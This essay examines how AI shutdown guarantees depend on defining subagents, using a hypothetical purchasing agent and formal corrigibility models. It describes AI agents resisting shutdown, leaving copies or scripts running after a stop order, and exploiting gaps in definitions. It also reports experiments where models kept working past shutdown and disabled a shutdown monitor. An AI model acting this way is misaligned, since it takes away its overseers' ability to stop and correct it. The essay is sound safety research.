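# What counts as creating a subagent: delegation and agent boundaries in AI shutdown guarantees

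## Shutdown guarantees and the agents an AI creates

A shutdown guarantee is a claim, proved or argued, that an AI system will stop when the people in charge of it order it to. A simple program stops when somebody ends its process. Shutdown is harder for a system that can act on its surroundings, because copies of the system, independently running programs it wrote, AI models it instructed and people it paid may carry on with the task after it stops. Every guarantee therefore has a scope, the set of systems and processes that must stop for the guarantee to hold. That scope depends in part on which things count as agents that the AI created. AI safety researchers call these agents subagents but have not agreed on a definition.

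An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses its actions for their expected effects. A program that compares chess moves by where they are likely to lead is an agent in this sense, though people disagree about whether a thermostat is. An agent has one or more principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts and who may order it to stop. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. It adds that Anthropic would like Claude to comply when the company genuinely asks it to pause or stop, and to voice any disagreement instead of working against the request.

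Much of the theory describes an agent by its utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. For each action it could take, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, scores 9. Proofs about shutdown usually describe agents this way. For instance, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that in a one-round model, an agent will always wait for a human's decision if its utility function puts deference to the human far enough above its task.

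The case for proving that an agent will shut down rests on the concern that it might resist. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to, and points out that many goals give a powerful agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it achieves more by staying on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that showing survival serves one goal does not show that it serves them all taken together. The question of subagents arises whoever is right, because an agent can accept its own shutdown and still leave other agents running.

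### The five requirements of 2015

The requirement that created agents should stop too comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair safety measures that break (or at least report the breakage), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

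To make this precise they used a small model with three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action. The programmers start with two utility functions. One, call it N, is a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want from the agent in normal operation. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine N and S into a single utility function that meets five requirements:

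1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
4. It has an incentive to construct subagents and successor agents "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands".
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

A successor here is an agent that takes over from the one that made it, and it can be a modified version of the same system.

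Meeting the second and third requirements together already takes some care. An agent that gets too little utility from shutting down has reason to keep people away from the button, and one that gets too much has reason to make someone press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues examined a remedy that makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. When someone presses it, the agent receives S plus a correction equal to the N it could have expected without a press minus the S it can expect with one. Its expected utility is then the same in both cases, so it has no incentive to change the odds of a press.

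This is why the fourth requirement fails. The paper describes an agent starting a construction project in which software it creates will run the heavy machinery. Suppose that code to halt the machines when the button is pressed takes the agent a little time to write, so that N is 99 with the code and 100 without it. Suppose also that, after a press, S is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going. With the halting code, the correction is 99 − 0, and the agent ends up with 99 after a press. Without it, the correction is 100 + 1,000, and the agent ends up with −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent therefore scores one point higher without the code whether or not anyone presses the button, and this would still be true if the penalty were a million. These numbers are only illustrative, but the paper includes a proof of the general result. Such an agent shuts itself down when ordered but will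 not accept even a small loss to make its creations shut down too.

The fourth requirement does not follow from the others, so somebody has to build it in, which requires knowing what it covers. In the simplest version of the model, S depends only on the agent's last action, for example on whether the original hardware switches off. This no longer works once an agent can create other agents, so Soares and colleagues make S depend on the first action as well, for example on whether the agent built a successor that nobody can shut down. They then assume that S gives a poor rating to any action that removes the agent's ability to shut down fully, including the creation of unresponsive subagents. That assumption would have to include a definition of a subagent, but they never give one. They use the terms "subagents", "successor agents", "subsystems" and "new agents" as though readers would already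 know what counts as one.

The machinery example does not settle the matter either. Software that steers a crane might plan ahead, or it might follow a fixed routine, in which case it is hardly an agent in the sense given above. Soares and colleagues evidently want it to stop in either case. In fairness, they were asking whether any utility function could meet their requirements, and they offered the model as a toy. They also acknowledged that "shut down" is hard to define. An agent that has begun to put up a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of the machinery at once, but taking the structure down safely would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. They also did not want the agent to pass on shutdown behaviour regardless of the effort involved, because it might then use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They left open how much effort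 the fourth requirement justifies, given that the fifth requires the agent to get on with its work.

What counts as creating a subagent is still undefined. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) extends a result about corrigible goals to subagents and successors, but it assumes it is known which actions create incorrigible ones and leaves a full account of which actions create agents out of scope. Armstrong, one of the four original authors, wrote a short post later in 2015, *The subagent problem is really hard*, which calls a subagent almost impossible to define. It lists awkward candidates: a corporation, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, an employee, a human whom the AI has seduced, a catchy idea spreading through the population, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which might be conceptual art or a slow computer.

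### A purchasing agent and its five helpers

Armstrong's list is deliberately strange. The difficulty shows up just as well in office work.

A company that manages buildings gives an AI agent a budget to buy 10,000 air filters. The agent's principal is the head of purchasing, who has a shutdown button. On its first day, the agent starts two copies of itself so that three of them can approach suppliers at once. It writes a short script that places a repeat order every night. It prompts another firm's language model to negotiate with a supplier by email. It hires a courier to fetch a sample batch from a warehouse. To decide what to buy where, it runs an internal search that generates thousands of purchasing plans and scores each one. In the evening, the head of purchasing notices that the agent is overpaying and presses the button. The original agent stops within a second, but suppose everything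 else carries on. Does that break the shutdown guarantee?

Most people will say that the copies break the guarantee, because they have the same goal and abilities as the original, and a button that stops one buyer out of three achieves little. It is less clear which requirement has failed. If a copy is the same agent, then the agent has not shut down and the first requirement fails. If a copy is a new agent, the fourth requirement applies, and a defender of the guarantee can reply that each copy does obey shutdown commands but nobody has sent it one. "Obey shutdown commands" could mean that a subagent stops when someone presses the original's button, or only that it stops when someone orders it to. The cranes on the building site were supposed to halt at the one button, which favours the first, stricter reading. But a principal who wants to stop a single run that has gone wrong may be glad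 that the other two keep running. The model a system runs also doesn't determine whose work it is doing. Anthropic, for example, envisages negotiations in which one instance of Claude acts for one person and another instance acts for the other side.

The script is only a few lines long and doesn't weigh options, so it isn't an agent by the rough definition above. Yet it is the helper most certain to do what the head of purchasing wanted to prevent, because it will buy more filters tonight. Someone who judges the guarantee by what happens after shutdown will call it broken, while someone who cares about what kind of thing is acting may compare the script to an order already in the post, which is a nuisance but doesn't show that the machine disobeyed. A commenter under Armstrong's post leaned towards the second view, remarking that subagents short of superintelligence are much less dangerous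 without their controller. Some existing software is stricter. In Nous Research's agent software, background processes belong to the agent that started them, and closing a child agent (one that another agent has set to work) ends its remaining processes but not those of its parent or siblings. Even a rule like that could miss the nightly script, which may not be running when the shutdown button is pressed, only listed in a scheduler to run later.

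The negotiating model is clearly capable enough, and may well be more capable than the agent that prompted it. But the fourth requirement uses the verb "construct", and the purchasing agent did not construct this model. Another firm trained it and runs it for its own customers. It would be absurd to switch off the whole model because one buyer of air filters pressed a button, though reasonable to end that buyer's negotiation. Perhaps, then, the subagent is the conversation, with its instructions and target price, rather than the underlying model. Yet if prompting is enough to create a subagent, one has to explain why the supplier's sales bot is not another, since it too is writing emails only because the purchasing agent got in touch. The obvious answer is that the sales bot works for the supplier, but whose side a system is on has little to do with who created it.

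An AI agent can already hire a human courier. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, gives collecting a package as a sample task. Few would want a guarantee under which a button stops a person, but many would still want someone to call off the errand. This is easier with the courier than with the script, since a phone call is enough. However, the agent that knows the number has just shut down, and if it must stay on for five minutes to cancel its bookings, it is in the same position as the builder with the half-finished building. Intuitions also depend on the details of the job. A courier who fetches one box and goes home doesn't seem to be part of the AI, but a courier with a company card and instructions to keep buying filters until there are 10,000, whatever anyone at the office says, seems much more like the copies.

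The internal search would ordinarily end when the agent does. But suppose the agent had sent the scoring to a rented server, which runs for another three hours, ranking plans that nobody will read. The search could count as part of the agent, in which case the agent has not fully shut down. It could count as a subagent, since it looks for the best way to get 10,000 filters. Or it could count as arithmetic and be allowed to finish. That last answer works as long as nothing acts on the ranking, but if the server passes the top plan straight to the ordering system, the search will lead to a purchase. Another commenter under Armstrong's post held that we all comprise subagents, in the form of mental modules and decision processes. On that view, the purchasing agent may have been creating subagents every time it compared two quotes.

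## Why a shutdown guarantee needs a boundary

The purchasing agent's helpers are hard to classify, and it is fair to ask why anybody needs to classify them. The head of purchasing wants the buying to stop and could perhaps deal with each helper as it turns up. The argument for settling the matter in advance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A shutdown guarantee states, of some set of things, that all of them will stop.
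2. If the set is too narrow, the agent's work can continue outside it, and an agent that gains from continuing will choose helpers that the definition misses.
3. If the set is too wide, either the agent can do nothing useful or stopping it does harm.
4. So the set needs a principled definition, meaning a rule that sorts unfamiliar cases for a reason connected with the purpose of shutdown.

Trying to avoid premise 1 by guaranteeing a result, such as that nobody buys more filters after someone presses the button, promises too much, because the company's own staff may properly order filters tomorrow. Promising only that nobody will buy filters on the agent's behalf brings back the question of who is acting for the agent. The guarantee could also cover a set containing only the original process. That guarantee may well be provable, but the purchasing agent would meet it even while its two copies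 kept negotiating with suppliers.

### When the set is too narrow

Work can outlast a shutdown without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, describes agents that keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after somebody terminates the supervisor agent that launched them. It attributes this to poor management of the agents' identities and lifecycles, and recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt its children. This works only for children the system has on record. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers how to test AI agents safely, counts scheduled actions and independently running programs, as well as delegated work, among the things that can outlast a shutdown. It adds that other agents may have used the first agent's information to start work of their own. Stopping an agent can also trigger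 new activity. For example, the purchasing agent might have arranged for a bulk order to go out whenever it missed a daily check-in.

When a shutdown procedure has many processes to stop, a small error rate is enough to spoil the guarantee. Suppose an agent has created 100 processes and the procedure catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability of catching them all is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. To be 99% sure of catching all 100, the procedure would have to catch each one with a probability of about 0.9999. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, which can raise or lower the chance of catching every process. Overlooking scheduled jobs does no harm if there are none, but if all 100 processes are scheduled jobs, the procedure will miss every one.

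These are the odds of an accident, but an agent that benefits from whatever survives will try to make something survive. Armstrong argued in 2016 that an imperfect definition of a subagent is an excuse to create one that skirts the definition. Armstrong also pointed out that a powerful subagent can get around many restrictions unrelated to shutdown. If an AI has a limit on its energy use or must stay within a certain space, it can make something else that uses more energy or goes further. A spending limit on the purchasing agent would do little if a helper could open its own account.

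*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes the mechanism. Suppose an agent ranks some action X highest, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X and everything like it. The agent may then choose the action most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

An agent that picks the best way to reach its goal may choose a method the shutdown procedure doesn't cover far more often than it would by chance. Suppose the purchasing agent has 1,000 ways to set up a repeat order and the procedure covers 990 of them. If it picked at random, it would choose an uncovered method one time in a hundred. But suppose it scores each method by how many filters it expects to get, and thinks a shutdown is possible. The ten uncovered methods keep working after a shutdown, so if they are otherwise as good as the rest, they score highest and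 the agent picks one of them every time. Covering five of the ten would raise coverage from 99% to 99.5% and halve the number of accidental escapes, but this agent would still pick one of the other five. It need not be hostile or even know that a guarantee exists, since it is only comparing ways of getting filters.

### When the set is too wide

Requiring everything the agent has set in motion to stop, as a precaution, would make the guarantee too broad. Combined with the requirement to create only things that obey shutdown commands, it would rule out most of the purchasing agent's job. An order sets warehouse workers, a bank and a delivery firm to work, and none of them will stop because another company shuts down its agent. The agent could hardly even send an email, since the person who reads it might act on it.

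Suppose instead that the agent may do all this and the button halts everything. As Soares and colleagues' example of the half-finished building showed, an abrupt stop can endanger people nearby. *Safe AI Evaluation* also warns that incomplete task records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. If nobody can tell which jobs on a shared server belong to the purchasing agent, the cautious course is to stop the whole server, which may also be running payroll. A head of purchasing who knows this will hesitate to press the button. A very wide guarantee can therefore leave the principal with less control in practice than a narrower one.

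A shutdown guarantee without a boundary can also be false. As *Safe AI Evaluation* notes, a shutdown can stop only what the evaluator still controls, and it can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's systems or recall information that has already got out. Nobody at the property company can keep a guarantee that covers the supplier's order database.

Not every AI system needs a principled definition of a subagent. If an agent runs in a sealed computing environment, with no network connection and nobody to hire, the shutdown guarantee can cover everything in that environment. This probably includes a few harmless processes, but stopping them does little harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise says that stray sub-agents can arise only where a deployment lets agents delegate to other agents and launch them. The case for a definition is much stronger for a system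 like the purchasing agent, which has money, email and general-purpose tools. Any list of its possible helpers will be incomplete, and a blanket rule would stop the payroll, so whoever sets the boundary needs a reason to include the nightly script and leave out the supplier's sales bot. A guarantee could instead limit how much influence an agent's creations may have, without deciding which of them are subagents, but that would still require a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

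### Removing the reason to evade

Premise 2 assumes an agent that gains from continuing. One might reply that nobody should build such an agent, which is the view Soares and colleagues took. They considered adding penalties to an agent's utility function for deception, blocking access to the shutdown button and building new agents without shutdown buttons, but found this approach generally unsatisfactory.

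Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises one utility function, U, and believes that its programmers meant to give it another. If the programmers notice the difference, they may change the agent, which would be bad according to U, so the agent has an incentive to make them think that nothing is wrong. A penalty for deception leaves that incentive in place and encourages the agent to look for "exotic ways" of influencing the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues object to this search even if it is likely to fail, because people who program a computer to look for ways of harming them have already made a mistake. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They argue that it is better to design an agent that never has the incentive,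 and such an agent would not look for gaps in a definition of subagents.

This is a good case against relying on penalties, but it doesn't show that a definition is unnecessary. An agent with no interest in evading shutdown may still leave things running, as the indifferent agent on the building site does. A similarly indifferent purchasing agent might write its nightly script because that is the easiest way to place repeat orders. Its designers would have to give it a reason to prefer a script that stops when the shutdown button is pressed, and specify which of its creations that reason applies to. Thornley, who proposes an agent that will not give anything up to influence when it is shut down, observes that perfect copies of such an agent would share this trait, but that doesn't cover the nightly script, because it isn't a copy.

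Removing one incentive can introduce another. In a further example from Soares and colleagues, the indifferent agent is about to watch a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects to score 5. As before, if the button is pressed, the agent receives the score it could have expected without a press. Now suppose the agent builds a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the agent receives 10 whether or not the arm presses the button. It therefore prefers to build the arm, though it was supposed to have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this, but they expected the agent's failure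 to pass on shutdown behaviour to be harder to fix.

Still, if somebody built an agent with no reason to evade shutdown, the exact wording of the definition would matter much less. The definition would only have to cover accidents, and a rule that misses one process in ten thousand may be good enough for that.

### Leaving the hard cases to people

Thornley says that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on human preferences. An agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user. Something similar seems true of helpers. Whether the courier should turn back depends on what the head of purchasing was worried about, and a formula written months earlier may not reflect that worry well. Perhaps the guarantee should leave the decision to a responsible person.

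People can decide only about things they know exist. By the evening, the purchasing agent and its two copies may have started hundreds of processes and exchanged thousands of messages. *Safe AI Evaluation* calls for reliable records that the agents cannot modify, followed by a check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Somebody has to decide what goes into those records. A log of every file and email would contain the necessary information but be too long to search quickly, and a shorter log would omit anything its designer did not think of as a helper. The agent could instead ask permission before creating anything doubtful, but it would need a way to tell which cases were doubtful.

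A guarantee could also promise to stop "whatever the head of purchasing would want stopped". The boundary would then depend on that person's opinion, which an agent that gained from continuing would have a reason to influence. Thornley instead treats the complexity of human preferences as a reason to look for simpler conditions that still keep an agent from resisting shutdown, because developers may fail to train it to respect those preferences reliably.

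People's judgements might be more useful as training examples. The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could work out the restriction its designers intended from a series of specific prohibitions, or patches. One commenter doubted that a system would ever take a patch to mean only "don't break white vases", and argued that people who patch today's software know it well enough to write fairly general patches.

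That is plausible for vases, since people largely agree about which ones they want left whole. They are less likely to agree about whether the hired negotiator is a subagent or a service, and the agent will not learn a settled rule from conflicting examples. Whatever it learns will also be a boundary, though an unwritten one. If the agent still gains from continuing, it can look for gaps in a learned rule as easily as in a written one.

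### Corrigibility as the only aim

So far, shutdown has been a constraint on an agent whose main goal is something else. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility the goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose only goal is to empower their principal to guide, correct and control them. Such an agent would follow an instruction to buy air filters because giving instructions is one way a principal controls an agent. It would also shut down without protest, report its own flaws, and ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. Harms wants all these behaviours to follow from the single goal rather than be trained as separate goals, because an agent with several goals may sacrifice one for another.

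An agent like this should follow the spirit of a shutdown rule. It has no reason to create a helper that falls outside the rule's definition of a subagent, because such a helper would weaken the principal's control. In one of Harms's stories, the principal tells an agent to build a chip factory and suggests that it copy itself to speed up the work. The agent is reluctant, makes sure the principal understands the risks, and then tests every copy to check that it is corrigible too. In another, a ship's captain orders an AI to deactivate while it is maintaining the life-support system. An AI trained only to switch off at once might let the crew die, while Harms's would point out the problem and offer to reassemble the system first.

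Of the three replies, this comes closest to making a definition of subagents unnecessary. The agent would only have to ask whether the head of purchasing could still stop the nightly script, not whether the script is a subagent. The same question applies equally well to the copies and the courier. The agent might set up the repeat order so that somebody has to confirm it each evening.

A shutdown guarantee still needs a boundary to define how far the principal's control should extend. Potham and Harms want that control to cover the agent's architecture, goals and actions, as well as the consequences of those actions. The consequences include the extra shift at the supplier's warehouse, so the set is again very wide. An agent that tried to keep every consequence correctable would constantly ask for advice. Harms accepts that a corrigible agent could be a nuisance, and imagines one half-following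 its principal around the house so that he can correct it. To be useful, the agent has to judge which consequences matter enough to raise.

Harms's outline of the concepts a corrigible agent needs also divides the world into agents and non-agents. Harms counts goldfish and humans as agents and rocks as non-agents, and is unsure about corporations and trees but leans towards counting them as agents. A corrigible agent must also identify its principal correctly, and Harms describes this as one of the weaker points of the strategy.

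It is also unclear whether anyone can train an agent to have this single aim. Potham and Harms propose a research programme that includes tests on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but they report no results and leave whether corrigibility survives self-modification to later research. Harms had earlier tried to express the aim mathematically. The formula measured a person's power by how much better things turn out, judged by a given set of values, when the person acts on those values than when the action comes from other values drawn at random.

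Harms later found that an agent could score well by making the second case terrible. In that case, the person's actions match their real values, as they normally do, so the formula rewarded ruining the actual world. Harms discarded the formula but kept the broader strategy.

Even if the training worked, whoever certifies the purchasing agent would need to know what to check after the button is pressed, and the agent's good intentions don't tell them that. Harms would also keep ordinary off-switches, preferably several, that cut the power whatever the agent thinks, and whoever installs them has to decide which machines to connect.

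## What models and tests of shutdown assume about created agents

Anyone who proves a theorem about shutdown has to specify what the off-switch controls. The proof needs symbols for the agent, the order to stop, and the stopping itself, and at least one of these symbols depends on which created agents must also stop. In each of the main formal treatments, we can identify that symbol and ask who decides what it covers.

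### Shutdown as a score and as a variable

Soares and colleagues represent shutdown with a utility function, S. In its simplest version, S depends only on the agent's last action, so a purchasing agent that starts two copies of itself and then ends its own process receives the maximum utility.

In the fuller version, S also depends on the first action, and the programmers have to define the boundary through that dependence. The model doesn't represent whether the copies are still running at the end, so the programmers must work this out for every combination of actions (starting a copy, writing the script, phoning the courier) and build the answers into S. Soares and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that programmers have such a function.

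*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) does give the model a quantity for this. It uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others and what changes if somebody sets one from outside. Five variables form a chain: D1 is the agent's earlier decisions, H is the human's request, D2 is the agent's decision whether to obey, S is whether the system has shut down, and U is how well things turn out for the human. (This S is unrelated to the utility function above.) H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that shutdown has happened.

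Carey and Everitt define S as whether the AI system "(and any subagents)" has shut down. They separate S from D2 partly to cover an agent that decides to obey but can't fully stop because D1 created subagents that ignore orders. They call an agent obedient if S is certain to be 0 whenever someone sets H to 0, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. They note that an obedient agent meets the requirement on created agents because the definition of S already includes them. This holds only because of the phrase in brackets, and no equation in the model determines which processes count as subagents.

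Carey and Everitt's first theorem covers an obedient agent under two further conditions. The agent must ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and shutdown must leave the human with an expected U of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. They prove that the agent's expected benefit to the human is then also at least 0. Suppose the purchasing agent has saved the company 10 by the evening, and its copies will waste 6 overnight if they carry on. The head of purchasing presses the button, but only the original stops.

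This agent is obedient if S covers only the original process, but disobedient if S also covers the copies. On the narrow reading, it meets the condition on shutdown too, because 10 − 6 = 4. The theorem therefore applies, and its conclusion is correct, since the company ends up 4 ahead. The theorem holds on both readings because U includes the damage whatever its source. But on the narrow reading it doesn't show that the principal can stop the buying, which is the purpose of a shutdown guarantee.

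Carey and Everitt see it as an advantage that their definition concerns behaviour, because people can test for it without looking inside the agent. A tester would still need to know where to look to observe S. The running example in *Human Control* is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. Asked to shut down, it might open a new chat window and continue there, which Carey and Everitt treat as a failure to shut down. Few people would dispute that, but they might disagree about whether a chatbot has shut down if it closes its window after sending the user a link to another company's chatbot, with a note on how to keep the conversation going.

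### An incentive in place of a definition

The model in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) starts with no boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. A world state contains everything there is, and a function p gives the probability that one state follows another after a given action. The agent, its sub-agents, the people around it and the weather are all processes inside p. Holtman can therefore let the agent build anything without first defining a sub-agent. The question of what counts as one arises again with the reward function, which has to specify what the world should look like after someone presses the button.

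Holtman's example is an AI in charge of a car factory. Each petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until people press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. The AI can build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent that either responds to a stop signal or can't receive any signal, and both options have the same price. In Holtman's simulation, an agent that is indifferent to the button is also indifferent between the two sub-agents. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state of the world in which an agent with the shutdown goal could not reach a minimum score. With this penalty, the AI builds the line that it can stop.

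This works without a definition of a sub-agent because the shutdown goal counts only cars. But Holtman also describes a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. Since engines are not finished cars, the AI isn't penalised for those made after the button press, and it has no reason to give this sub-agent a stop function. The purchasing agent's designers would face the same problem if they penalised only filters bought after shutdown, because a helper that kept negotiating prices without placing an order would not be penalised.

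One way to close the gap would be to penalise the AI for every unstoppable sub-agent it created. Holtman points out that designers would then have to define "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. To illustrate the difficulty, Holtman imagines that the AI has founded and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the AI's cars. After the button press, the AI will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it has the right to disband the club, and whether it would have to stop the members from starting another with their own money. Property rights might help here, because "stop" could then mean reducing motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the AI owns. Society could also ensure that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest way to build a sub-agent.

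Holtman leaves these ideas undeveloped and instead assumes that advanced agents will avoid building unstoppable sub-agents anyway. Holtman reasons that an agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know exactly which sub-goals it will have tomorrow, so it benefits from helpers it can stop and redirect, even if the controls require extra resources. Holtman says the finished design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, but the claim that it meets the one on created agents depends on this prediction of how agents will behave.

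The forecast is plausible for some helpers, since the purchasing agent may well have reason to move a copy from one supplier to another. It is less plausible for a helper that uses few resources and has a settled job, such as the nightly script, because an agent that is sure it will need more filters gains little from being able to cancel the order.

It also matters who controls the sub-agents. Holtman's incentive is for the agent to keep that control itself. This is enough in the car factory because the main agent stays on after the button press, switches to electric cars and sends the stop signal. The signal takes a step to arrive, so the second line makes another ten petrol cars. But the purchasing agent stops within a second, so unless its shutdown routine includes sending stop signals, the head of purchasing gets no benefit from the control the agent kept over its helpers.

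### Creation as a labelled action

Another approach puts the boundary at the moment of creation. Nayebi extends the one-round model to many rounds and gives the agent a command, spawn(θ), that starts a new process. The argument θ, which can be source code, a model's weights or a prompt, determines how that process behaves. The state of the world includes a description of every active sub-agent. Nayebi requires "corrigible progeny", meaning that every spawned sub-agent must allow shutdown, leave the off-switch alone and spawn only sub-agents that do the same.

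In the theorem for this setting, Nayebi meets the requirement by definition, because spawn passes the original agent's values on to whatever it starts. The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the limit is zero if the agent has learned its values perfectly and plans perfectly. Failure means that in some round the original agent acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or takes an irreversible step. This definition of failure doesn't cover what the sub-agents do, so any assurance about them comes from how Nayebi defines spawn.

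The purchasing agent's copies fit this definition well, since copying the weights copies the values. The nightly script fits badly, because Nayebi's agent has five separate utility functions and a few lines of code that place an order can't contain them. An agent restricted to spawning things that share its values could not spawn the script, but it might not need the spawn command. Nayebi leaves the rest of the action list to whoever applies the model and mentions "write" as another possible command. An agent that writes a line into a scheduler has used "write", so the inheritance rule doesn't apply. The negotiating model is also hard to classify, because the purchasing agent supplies its prompt but another firm supplied its values. The courier is not a process, so hiring one would presumably be yet another command. The person who draws up the list of commands therefore decides which helpers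 count as subagents.

The model also leaves out what happens after shutdown. Once the agent or the human chooses shutdown, the state of the world stays fixed for the rest of the game. This simplification is common, but it leaves no round in which the nightly script could run and place an order.

Nayebi acknowledges that inheritance can fail, since an attacker might overwrite a sub-agent's values. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one can build an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if it finishes. A checker that worked on every agent could therefore determine whether any program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Nayebi shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. For the script, the check would have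 to cover enough steps to reach the hour when it places its order, and somebody would first have to recognise the script as something to check.

Hudson handles created agents with a single set of actions, A_NRC, which contains every action that creates an agent that is not recursively corrigible. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives its owner a reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Hudson subtracts a penalty from the original goal's value for each action in the set. The penalty is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If the values run from 2 to 10, for example, a penalty of 9 lowers an action with a value of 10 to 1, below any action outside the set. Hudson then makes this penalised goal corrigible and proves that the result is recursively corrigible.

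The penalty is so large that the agent will avoid any action in the set, however useful, as long as it has any alternative. Actions outside the set incur no penalty. Hudson doesn't define the set, but suggests that in the short term people could approximate it by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The purchasing agent copied a network, wrote a script, prompted a model, hired a courier and searched through plans, but none of these would be in the approximated set because none involves training a network. The approximation would cover an AI that trains its own replacement, but an agent that can launch and prompt existing models has little need to train a new one.

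### When a trajectory ends

Thornley proposes an agent that will not give anything up to influence when it is shut down, so the proposal needs a way to determine when shutdown happens. Thornley represents the agent's possible lives as trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and measures their length by the number of steps the agent takes before it shuts down. The agent is meant to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Length is simple to measure for a single process, so if the purchasing agent works for two hours and shuts down in the third, the length is two hours. If its copies carry on for another eight hours, the length depends on what counts as the agent. It is two hours for the original process alone and ten for all three processes together.

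Each answer has a drawback. If only the original counts, two trajectories can have the same length even though the copies survive in one and stop in the other, and nothing prevents the agent from preferring the one in which they survive. If it cares about filters bought after its own shutdown, it may even pay to keep the copies running. Likewise, each copy would do nothing to protect itself but could have a reason to protect the other two.

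If all three copies count as one agent, its trajectory ends when the last copy stops, and the agent will give up nothing to postpone that moment. But stopping only one copy would leave the trajectory's length unchanged, so the agent could have a preference against it and might resist. A principal who wants to be able to stop either one copy or all of them would need each copy to count as a separate agent and, at the same time, all three to count as one.

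In a 2026 reply to a reader's question, Thornley conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents, but gave two reasons for being less worried. First, perfect copies share the original's attitude to shutdown, and a capable copy without that attitude would probably take some training to produce. The original would then have its own alignment problem, getting the new agent to do what it wants, and people could watch for such training. Second, an agent that won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown won't give up anything to create subagents in secret either, so people would probably notice its attempts.

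The first reason is sound for successors that an agent makes by altering itself, but neither the script nor the negotiating model requires training. The second reduces the danger of deliberate concealment, but administrators may overlook the purchasing agent's script even though it was never hidden. Any of them can open the scheduler that contains it, but they may miss it among hundreds of other entries or because nobody told them that a repeat order could matter.

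### What the tests count

Tests of real language models also involve a boundary, set by the rule for judging whether a model has stopped. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered further questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so between 88% and 95% of the time.

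When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep calling for the next problem. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. It is weaker still as evidence about created agents, because a model that shut down on time but left another process running would have counted as compliant.

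Hudson measured how often three models would disable a monitor that could shut them down. The models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that the monitor would shut them down if it detected that intention. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt gave them the corrigible version of the goal. This supports Hudson's basic method, but the experiment tested only how models respond to their own shutdown, not the extension to created agents.

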